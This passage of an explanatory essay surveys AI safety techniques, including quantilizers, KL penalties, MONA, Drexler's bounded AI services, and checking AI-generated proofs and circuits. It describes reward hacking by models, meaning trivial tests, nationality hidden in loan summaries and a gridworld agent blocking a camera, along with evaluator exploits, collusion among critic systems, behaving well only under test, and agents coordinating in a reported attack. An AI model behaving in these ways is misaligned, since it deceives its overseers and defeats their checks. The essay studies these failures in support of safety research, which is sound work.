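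The safety of choosing at random among high-scoring actions also depends on what fraction of them are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If there are also 999 legitimate ways to get a high reading, a robot that chooses at random among all 1,000 will almost always avoid the shower. If half of the high readings come from faults, it will exploit a fault half the time.

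### Linked decisions and unsafe starting points

The factor of 1 ÷ q applies to a single choice. Suppose an AI makes three choices in a row, each with q = 1%, and a disaster requires one particular option every time. Each choice can make the dangerous option 100 times likelier, so the disastrous sequence can become a million times likelier. A base risk of one in a million could then rise to as much as 100%. Risks that depend on only one decision are less of a problem because they add up instead of multiplying. A thousand decisions, each with a risk of at most one in 10,000, carry a total risk of at most 10%.

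A designer could restore the original limit by making each choice less selective. But to hold the overall factor at 100 over ten choices, each choice would have to keep the top 63% of options, which is barely selective. The alternative is to quantilize over complete plans, but this requires a trusted distribution of such plans, and the AI has to commit to a plan before it knows how the early steps will turn out. Modern agents may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, so this weakness affects the systems that companies most want to sell.

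An unsafe base distribution is just as serious a problem. If 2% of its actions would be catastrophic, then at q = 1% the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is 200%, which provides no protection. Rare dangers are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that the base risk is below one in a million, developers would need about three million trials without a catastrophe. A language model that imitates people is a convenient base, but it has learned from text that includes fraud and computer viruses, and it makes mistakes of its own. Even a perfect imitation might be unsafe in a new setting. For example, a million copies of a trader who sells in a panic could crash the market, even though one such trader does little damage.

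### Best-of-n sampling

In the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers*, one participant describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. Developers start with a model they believe is safe, sample its answers to find the cutoff score for the top few per cent, and reject any answer below it. Keeping the best of n answers is simpler and works almost as well.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So choosing the best of 100 answers multiplies the expected harm by at most 100, the same factor as q = 1%.

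Both methods generate about 100 answers for each one they return, so a company would rather train a model that gives a good answer the first time. A researcher on risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, said that how to train a quantilizer directly is an open problem. Training a model to imitate its own best-of-100 answers would save computing, but each round could make harmful behaviour up to 100 times as likely. After three rounds, the model could be up to a million times as likely as the original to do something harmful.

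### Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

Developers who train models on people's ratings usually restrain them in a different way. They keep a copy of the model from before this training as a reference, and train the new version to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers that the new model gives. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes every answer it keeps 100 times as likely, so its divergence is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference.

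Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one answer becomes much more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a particular harmful answer once in a billion times and the new model gives it 1% of the time. The answer is now ten million times more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.2 bits. A quantilizer with q = 1% could raise the chance of the same answer to at most one in ten million.

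Kwa and colleagues proved that this gap can make the penalty useless when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1 ÷ t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. If the new model gives such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 20 points, with a divergence of 0.12 bits. If it gives answers with errors above a million instead, it needs only one in 100,000 to gain the same 20 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0002 bits. By choosing rarer and larger errors, a model can reach any average reward with almost no penalty, while its answers are on average no better than the reference model's.

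This shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. The model can then diverge only by about that amount, and once its reward is large, it may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by giving good answers.

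The Starling reward model doesn't seem to have this problem. If a model used the highest-scoring text from Kwa and colleagues' search 1% of the time, it would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a divergence of about 19 bits. It could gain far more with the same divergence by choosing the best of a very large number of ordinary answers. But Kwa and colleagues couldn't search every possible text, and other reward models may behave differently.

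Developers can also prevent the failure by putting an upper limit on the reward. This works well when extreme scores are meaningless, but badly when they reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Quantilizing limits the harm from heavy tails but doesn't solve the problem either. As q gets smaller, the results eventually stop improving, while the possible risk keeps rising.

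*When to use quantilization* makes a related criticism of systems that score each action on a mixture of reward and closeness to human behaviour. These systems tend to settle on a single action, so if that action has a hidden harm, the harm happens every time. Quantilizers avoid this by spreading their choices over many actions, but this also makes them less predictable and means they sometimes pass up the best options.

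### Approving one step at a time

Instead of making a system less selective, developers can shorten how far ahead its training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", developed this idea at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the reward for that step plus all the rewards that come later. A system can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make later rewards easier to get. MONA adjusts each step to increase

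reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer approves steps that look useful for the rest of the task, without waiting to see how they turn out. The system can still follow long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step. It gains nothing from a plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that very simple code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but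 wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, using the same rewards for both. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model it was a bad programmer, so the size of the difference may not carry over to normal use.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one after seeing only the rewritten version. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its summary. Given identical finances, it wrote that a Welsh applicant had a low debt-to-income ratio and that an English applicant had "very little disposable income". It scored higher than is possible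 without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The MONA version got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

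The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box in the hole. An agent with a long training horizon learned to block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although some settings still gave good results without cheating.

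How the overseer decides what to approve matters a great deal. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer approved a summary after letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The cheating came back because the copy responded to the summary's tone. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible. If a developer uses real results to make approval more accurate, MONA will gradually turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

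MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also learn to write a persuasive but misleading explanation for the overseer. Shorter steps leave less room for cheating but need more approvals. MONA gives a model no reason to learn to scheme across several steps, but it doesn't remove a habit of scheming the model picked up in earlier training.

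### Whether developers would accept the loss

These methods all give up some performance, and quantilizing quickly becomes riskier as the goal becomes more ambitious. For example, finding a one-in-a-billion drug design takes about 30 bits of selection. To keep the chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000, the base distribution would need a risk below one in ten trillion, which nobody could confirm. Quantilizing could make an AI about as good as a professional on an exceptionally good day, but it is poorly suited to making discoveries far beyond human ability.

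*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) takes a similar view. It argues that weakening optimisation uniformly would reduce performance too much, but is more favourable to short horizons. That seems right, because a uniform limit makes a system worse at everything, including harmless work, whereas MONA rules out only the plans that an overseer can't recognise as good.

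Some of those plans would be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, however, the score is exactly what the designers want, so there is little reason to use MONA. Where the score is unreliable, some of the reward lost by using MONA didn't reflect what the designers wanted, as the programming experiment showed.

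MONA also needs many more judgements than ordinary reinforcement learning, because every step must be judged. For 16 attempts at a 100-step task, ordinary reinforcement learning needs 16 final scores and MONA needs 1,600 judgements. AI systems could make most of them, but the model in training might then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in individual steps.

Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was still small and developers could usually detect and correct cheating. This advice is less sound now, because OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, and agents carry out much longer tasks with less supervision. Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases in which developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them. That exception probably covers more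 training now than it did then.

Companies would find MONA hardest to accept for work where dishonest methods can improve a measurable result. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, then to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. A company that trained its agents on profit alone would report better figures than a rival that used MONA, and customers might not find out why until something went wrong. Because competition is so strong, few companies are likely to give up that advantage unless a rule makes their rivals do the same. Compliance would at least be practical to check, because the training code shows whether later rewards affect earlier steps, whereas nobody can yet read a model's goals from its parameters.

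## Dividing hard problems among bounded AI services

MONA limits what one model can learn to plan, but that model still does the whole job. Eric Drexler proposed dividing the job among many systems. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that a collection of AI services could give people superintelligent-level help with almost any task, without a single agent that pursues lasting goals. Bostrom, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had helped make such an agent the usual picture of dangerous AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

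### What makes a service bounded

A service does a defined task with limited time and resources, then stops. Drexler's main example is translation. A superintelligent translator would need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, since texts refer to all of them, but it only translates text from one language into another. Political influence wouldn't improve the next translation within its time and resource limits, so training gives it no reason to seek any. Developers also select for speed and low cost, which tends to remove computation that doesn't help with the task.

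In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Evolution also combined book-writing, invention and planning with goals and drives in one mind, but engineers may not need to do the same.

The services together could still be general, because one of them would develop new services. If no existing service could read old land records, for instance, the development service would train a system to do it. Drexler therefore calls the arrangement "comprehensive AI services". Some of the services might be agents, but each would have a limited job.

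### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined one system rewriting itself. Drexler starts from the research and development people do to make AI. They invent training methods, write tests, search for better network designs and lay out chips. If AI eventually speeds up every human task, it will speed up these too, and the better AI that results will speed them up further. No system has to modify itself, and the system that designs chips doesn't have to know how to write tests.

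Drexler also thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build, because it would need all the same abilities inside one system, plus the independence to use them. In ordinary development, a model learns in the laboratory, and its developers then release a fixed version. Drexler compares this version to an expert who can no longer form new memories but can still solve hard problems. Developers can test it thoroughly and know that customers will get the system they tested.

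Drexler's account of AI research has held up well, since Claude now helps people build its successors without rewriting its own parameters. But the argument shows only that a self-modifying agent is unnecessary, and somebody may build one anyway. Dividing research among services also does not slow it down. Drexler expected automated AI development to have "no obvious limits" on its pace, and thought people could guide and monitor it without taking part in every step. Amodei's waiting period would matter just as much for a set of research services as for one agent, since either could shorten the time between generations.

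### Limiting what each system knows

An earlier proposal, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), relied on keeping systems ignorant. Drexler assumed that AI can already improve AI, that nobody understands what is inside the resulting systems, and that companies will use them anyway. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something.

Developers would first tell an AI system to produce the smallest program that could still learn a wide range of subjects. Facts take up space, so the smallest program would leave out any that it could learn later. Vocabulary is a clear example, because a program cannot deduce whether its teachers will speak English or Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language. A plan to manipulate the outside world also needs detailed facts about that world, so shrinking the program should remove the plan.

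Developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one speciality. A copy that designs hypersonic aircraft would study mechanics, heat and aerodynamics, but not politics. Developers could shrink each specialist again to remove whatever its job didn't require, perhaps including the ability to learn. They would restart it from the same saved version before every task, so that it couldn't carry information from one customer to the next.

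Language models, by contrast, acquire their general ability by training on enormous amounts of text about people, and nobody has shown how to produce that ability without such text. By 2019, Drexler had already relaxed the requirement of ignorance in his translation example. Restarting is still practical because a company can begin each task with a fresh copy of a model and give it only the relevant files. The copy then has little information about its present situation, though it still has a great deal about how people behave.

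### Designing a vaccine plant

Both reports sketch an engineering system made of separate parts. Suppose a health ministry uses such a system to design a plant that will make 100 million doses of vaccine a year.

| Service | Receives | Returns | Where a hidden long-term goal could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Officials' requests and answers | A formal specification | Requirements that only one kind of design can meet |
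| Proposers | The specification and engineering data | Complete designs | A remote-control link that would be useful later |
| Critics | A design, without the name of its proposer | Faults and the evidence for them | Silence about a serious fault |
| Forecasters | A design and a list of questions | Probabilities for cost, output and accidents | Figures that steer officials toward one design |
| Builders | One approved step, a budget and a deadline | A record of the work | Accounts or equipment left in place for later use |

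One proposer might suggest steel tanks and another disposable plastic ones. A critic points out that only one company makes the plastic ones, and a forecaster estimates a 15% chance that relying on a single supplier will delay production in the first year. Officials choose the steel tanks. A builder then gets permission to order twelve at a stated price, and returns the contract and receipts. The builder has no authority to choose the site or hire staff.

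How developers reward advice matters as much as how they divide the work. Suppose a design would be worth 100 points if the ministry built it. Officials have a 30% chance of choosing it if they hear about a flood risk and an 80% chance if they don't. An adviser rewarded for what happens can expect 30 points if it mentions the risk and 80 if it doesn't. Drexler would score advice by how good the result would be if people followed it. The adviser would then get 100 points whether or not it mentioned the risk, so it would gain nothing by hiding it.

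This removes one reason to manipulate people, but it is hard to apply. The ministry will see real results only for the design it builds, so most scores would have to come from simulations. Training could then teach the adviser to exploit errors in those simulations. Drexler also concedes that developers competing for customers may favour advice that people like to hear.

The process can go wrong even if no part of it has a hidden goal. A forecast is still a proxy, so the design that scores best out of a million may be the one the forecaster is most wrong about. The ministry could reduce this risk by having the last few designs checked by forecasters that were not used in the search.

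A planner that doesn't pursue its own survival could also return a dangerous plan. If the specification counts only doses, the best-scoring plan might be to take over the country's supply of glass vials or mislead the safety inspector. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who studied the 2019 report closely, accepted that bounding the planner can move such goals into the plan, but he thought this would be easier to deal with because people can at least read a plan before anyone carries it out.

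Drexler would also check plans with a model that predicts what people approve of. It would be trained on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events. Language models can already do much of this, and would predict that people disapprove of deceiving an inspector. They will be less useful when the harm depends on technical details that most people have never considered.

### Whether one agent would do the job better

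A vaccine plant is a favourable example because engineering firms already divide their work between specialists. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that most hard tasks divide as well. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo used his own critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. To write it, he needed an overall impression of the theory, which he had built up from reading and conversation and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. A learned division of labour might work better than one designed by people, but then nobody would know what each part was for. Ngo notes that if such parts counted as services, so would the lobes of a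 human brain, and that wouldn't make the brain any safer.

Shah similarly expected that, with enough data and computing power, one system trained end to end would beat a structured set of services at any particular task, although the structured set would cope better with unfamiliar situations. He expected structured systems to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, until larger models took those tasks over. Drexler replied that broad ability consists of many tasks with different inputs and outputs, so nobody can train all of it end to end, and that subjects such as ancient Greek and particle physics have few direct links.

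Language models have mostly proved Ngo and Shah right on this point. One network can now read Greek and do physics, and developers find it cheaper to train one large model than a separate one for each subject. Drexler's own report describes an early sign of this, a Google model that translated 12 language pairs almost as well as single-pair models while using no more parameters than one of them. A general model can still fill each role in the table separately, as long as it receives only what that role requires, so the success of general models doesn't show that one agent should run a whole project.

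Alexander raises the harder question of whether thinking well requires agency, since it involves choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to examine first. Branwen made a similar argument about tools, and Drexler's reply about bounded choices applies here too. Alexander also mentions tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler accepts that a service for such work might need to understand the world broadly and learn as it works, but denies that it would need its own goals. The abilities of such a system would differ very little from an agent's, so only the limits people placed around it would keep it bounded.

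### How services become an agent

Something has to decide which services to call and what to do with their answers, and Ngo worries about this coordinator. For the vaccine plant, it might manage a budget for three years and call on any of the other systems. It would need a broad understanding of the project and a long planning horizon, and if it had a bad goal, it could use every service to pursue that goal. Drexler would probably divide the coordinator's job as well, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete.

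A short program can easily assemble a simple agent by calling a planner and a builder in a loop. Ten thousand one-minute calls, run one after another, make a project that lasts about a week. Each call is bounded, but the project as a whole has a single aim and a memory of earlier work. Drexler himself warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems from safe components. He observed that circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out means to an end, with no sharp boundary between them.

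Limits on individual services are therefore not enough. The ministry would also need limits on the whole project, such as a total budget, an end date, and a list of systems the project may contact. Neither the planner nor the short program that calls it should be able to change these limits.

Drexler expects people to keep making the important decisions. They may have to let AI control a missile defence or trade shares because people react too slowly, but strategy usually allows time to think. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for an immediate response, yet planners worked on it for decades. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer leaders excellent options, so they would gain little by giving up control.

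Ngo thinks AI will replace people because it is more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep them and may give the AI an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler is probably right that powerful people will want to keep the final say, but they can have it without exercising any judgement. An official who must approve 400 steps a day has about a minute for each. The ministry would do better to have officials make a few decisions they have time to understand, with automatic limits on everything else, than to have them sign off on every purchase.

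### Keeping the services from colluding

The arrangement depends on critics and forecasters exposing bad proposals. If they collude to hide a proposal's flaws, dividing the work gives people false confidence. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
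| It works even if some of them refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | They make one-off decisions that the others mostly can't see |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about the wider situation |

He argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers want several proposals because that improves the best one, and varied critics because they notice different faults. Fixed copies that start each task afresh behave more consistently and, as a side effect, can't build a relationship with one another.

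Some theorists imagine superintelligent systems that never communicate but work out that others like them exist, and all decide to deceive people in the same way. Drexler replies that these systems would also work out that very different systems exist, including critics whose job is to catch them, and would therefore see that deception was likely to fail.

The benefit of using several critics depends heavily on how much their mistakes differ. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If five critics err independently, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the chance may stay at 30%. If they share a blind spot in only 5% of cases and err independently at the 30% rate in the rest, the chance that all five miss the fault is about 5.2%, and a hundred more critics wouldn't bring it below 5%.

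Real differences between AI services are hard to get. The cheapest way to fill every role is to give one company's model different instructions, and rival companies train their models on much of the same text. Drexler pointed out in 2023 that instructions and extra training can make copies of a model behave differently, but they don't guarantee that the copies will have different blind spots.

Joint training can also create hidden communication that nobody planned. In Google DeepMind's loan experiment, summaries carried hidden signals about nationality. A developer who wants separate services must therefore give up some of the gain from training them together, and Ngo and Shah expect that gain to make integrated systems outcompete separate ones.

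Ensuring that services can't communicate directly isn't easy either. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated during the attack on Hugging Face. Developers have to test isolation while the systems are running, since the systems may be able to communicate even if the plan was to prevent it.

A single honest critic can expose a bad design only if people can tell that the critic is right. If each of the five critics independently condemns 10% of good designs, about 41% of good designs will face at least one false accusation, and officials will start to ignore accusations. In mathematics, a proof checker could settle a dispute over whether a critic is right, but the ministry would need a physical test or an independent engineer.

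The ministry could test the critics by secretly adding known faults to some designs. If the critics caught all of 300 planted faults, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of faults of that kind. The result wouldn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, and a capable critic might recognise the test and behave well only during it. Drexler's claim that collusion "can readily be avoided" is therefore too strong. His conditions are a sensible guide to making collusion difficult, but at least two of them, real diversity and limited knowledge of the situation, become harder to meet as general models improve.

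### Misuse

People can still use well-bounded services to do great harm. The 2019 report lists several ways, including helping criminals, making addictive products and building dangerous agents. Alexander adds a worry from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to be better at tasks with measurable results than at vaguer ones. For example, a service can count a website's clicks much more easily than it can judge whether the site helped its readers. Companies that care only about clicks would then gain more from AI than those that want to be useful, even if every service worked as intended.

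A plant similar to one that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. The limits on information that hinder collusion between services also make this kind of misuse harder to detect. A service that receives only the specification for a tank can't determine what the tank is for, so a criminal could divide a weapons project into harmless-looking requests and send each one to a different service. A monitor therefore has to see enough of the whole project to judge its purpose, and has to be especially trustworthy because it holds that much information.

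Drexler hopes that services will strengthen defences before dangerous agents appear. Superintelligent security systems could find weaknesses, watch for unusual activity and contain an agent built later. This requires a period in which defenders have advanced services and nobody yet has an advanced agent. The hope was reasonable when agents seemed to need a separate breakthrough, but a company can now use the same general model as both a security service and an agent. Defenders therefore get a head start only if developers give them access first.

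Ngo also argued that researchers should concentrate on agents even if services arrive earlier, because agents are more likely to cause a catastrophe. In his example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. The figures are illustrative, and the comparison is less useful now that people build agents and services out of the same models and software. Work on permissions, monitoring and independent critics can reduce the risks from both.

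### How the forecast has fared

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He thought his general model of AI development still held, although language models were very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but one technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also granted that general agents looked easier to build than he had believed, and that dangerous ones could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. He still saw little value in building general agents, and expected reckless or malicious people to be the main threat.

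The products of 2025 and 2026 fit parts of the forecast. Companies usually release fixed versions of their models, then adapt them to particular jobs through instructions, tools and extra training. Automating many separate tasks has sped up AI research, with people setting the direction. This speedup has not involved anything like a lone program rewriting itself into a superintelligence.

Drexler's claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has proved much less accurate. Customers and companies want a system that can take a goal and finish the job, because dividing the job themselves takes time. Agents now offer this, and Claude already has a larger role in Anthropic's research than the advisers in his examples.

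The market therefore won't produce well-separated services by itself, but a customer can insist on them. A health ministry paying for a vaccine plant could require in the contract that the critics come from a different developer than the proposers and that no builder act beyond an approved step. This would add some cost and delay, but little compared with having to shut the plant down after it opens.

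## Problems whose answers can be checked, and AI that only predicts

When an independent check, such as a proof checker, can show that an answer is right, people can use a very strong optimiser without knowing its goal. Most practical problems have no such check. For these, some researchers want to build AI that predicts and explains but never acts.

### How a machine-checked proof works

Someone who wants a machine-checked proof first writes the statement to be proved in a precise language such as Lean. A person or an AI system then supplies the proof, a chain of steps that starts from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a short list of logical rules. One rule, for example, allows B to follow from "A" and "if A, then B". The kernel accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

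Finding a proof can take enormous effort even when checking it is easy. For example, discovering that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes many divisions, but confirming it takes only one multiplication. A sound proof-checking kernel will reject any attempted proof of a false statement, however much effort went into finding it, so the search can be as strong as anyone likes. Even a system with a hidden goal can only supply a valid proof or fail to. Goodhart's law doesn't apply here, because passing the check is the same thing as following from the axioms.

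A very capable system might look for a mistake in the kernel instead. Checking each proof with several independently written kernels makes such a mistake much harder to exploit, because a false proof would have to pass all of them. Compiling a Lean file can also run programs hidden in it, so a cautious laboratory would do the checking on an isolated computer.

The proof might contain a message meant to influence its readers. Yudkowsky has described a machine that avoids this by showing people only whether the proof is valid. If it tried to prove 4,000 statements, people would learn at most 4,000 bits, about as much as 500 characters of plain text can hold. He thinks such a machine might be safe, but he doesn't know of any theorem whose proof would protect the world from more dangerous AI.

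Mistakes in the statement are easier to miss. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 with number types that can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0, because these conventions make proofs simpler to write. Someone who forgets them may state a different theorem from the one they meant. A definition can also describe something that doesn't exist, in which case any claim about all such things can be proved. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis there is little to read, because the Lean community's library already contained a short statement of it, whereas Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long.

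### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Machine checking matters most when AI writes proofs faster than experts can read them. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August the company published ten more results, all on long-standing problems and with machine-checkable Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", which marks an unproved step.

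On 6 October, OpenAI announced a far larger release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so these figures don't give a success rate.

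Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the three came from a group of results without Lean proofs. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if the machine check catches errors.

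One manuscript claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis implies that this claim is true, because under the hypothesis all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's argument for the claim could still be wrong, since a faulty proof can reach a true conclusion.

If an expert needed a month to review each manuscript, reviewing the collection would take one person about 60 years. Lean removes most of the work of checking the logic, but people still have to decide whether a result is new and why it matters. OpenAI consulted a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results, but the group has not endorsed the results.

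### Automatic evaluators

Engineers often have a test that a program can run, even when they have no formal proof. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes using such a test to design quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations (gates) on qubits, the quantum version of bits. Researchers gave Claude plain-language specifications for eight circuits, and Claude wrote each design as a program. An evaluator checked whether the circuit worked and multiplied the number of qubits by the number of gates to get a score, where lower was better. Claude then used the result to improve its next design, with no human input between rounds.

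The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that Claude's designs used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs in seven of the eight tasks. The resources required fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by a factor of more than 9,100 for one decoder, which went from about 190,000 qubits to 2,395. The remaining task, a step in arithmetic on elliptic curves, took a single run of 53 hours. One resulting design has 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that the factor of 17 depends on which earlier design is used for comparison, because other published designs already used fewer gates with many more qubits.

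These results are less certain than a Lean proof. The evaluator tested only a sample of inputs, and its formula for the resources a circuit needs leaves out error correction and the connections between qubits. Nobody has run the circuits on a quantum computer. One decoder reserves 19 temporary qubits, but the worst case needs 665, so it fails about once in 10,000 runs on the kind of input the researchers studied. Random tests also reveal little about rare inputs or inputs an attacker has chosen.

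Tests can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. Those tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look weaker than they are. Other tests accept wrong solutions. *UTBoost* (Boxi Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 that SWE-bench's tests had marked as correct.

Accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake, because a strong search tends to find the wrong answers that a test fails to reject. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that the speed-ups were not real, and the company admitted that its system had used a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

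If an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad design in a million, a search through a thousand bad designs has a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes, while a search through ten million is almost certain to find one. So, unlike a sound kernel, an evaluator has to improve as the search gets stronger. Developers can run the evaluator on a separate computer, keep some tests secret, and confirm the winning design with a second evaluator that the search never used.

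### Correct answers that do harm

Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show whether people should have it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, which protects data using problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers chose these problems because even a quantum computer seemed unable to solve them quickly. Unreleased Claude models had found a faster quantum method for some of the problems behind two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

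The method is faster than existing attacks only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is much slower, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that outside reviewers estimated the attack would need a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that a machine able to run it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

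Anthropic nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. The reviewers, a group of 21 researchers, expect others to improve the attack soon but don't know whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, they advise continuing to adopt the new standards, combining them with schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that can switch quickly if one scheme fails.

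Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing the papers. The secrecy caused problems. On the Friday before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming, but that it wouldn't endanger systems in use. On the Sunday, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website without explaining it, and people began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption that banks rely on. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic.

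A careful review is worth a few days of rumours. The choice would have been much harder if the attack had worked on real keys. Defenders would have needed to know about it, but replacing encryption takes years, and thieves who had saved encrypted data could have decrypted it once they had the method and a suitable computer. A proof checker would have accepted the working attack as readily as the harmless one.

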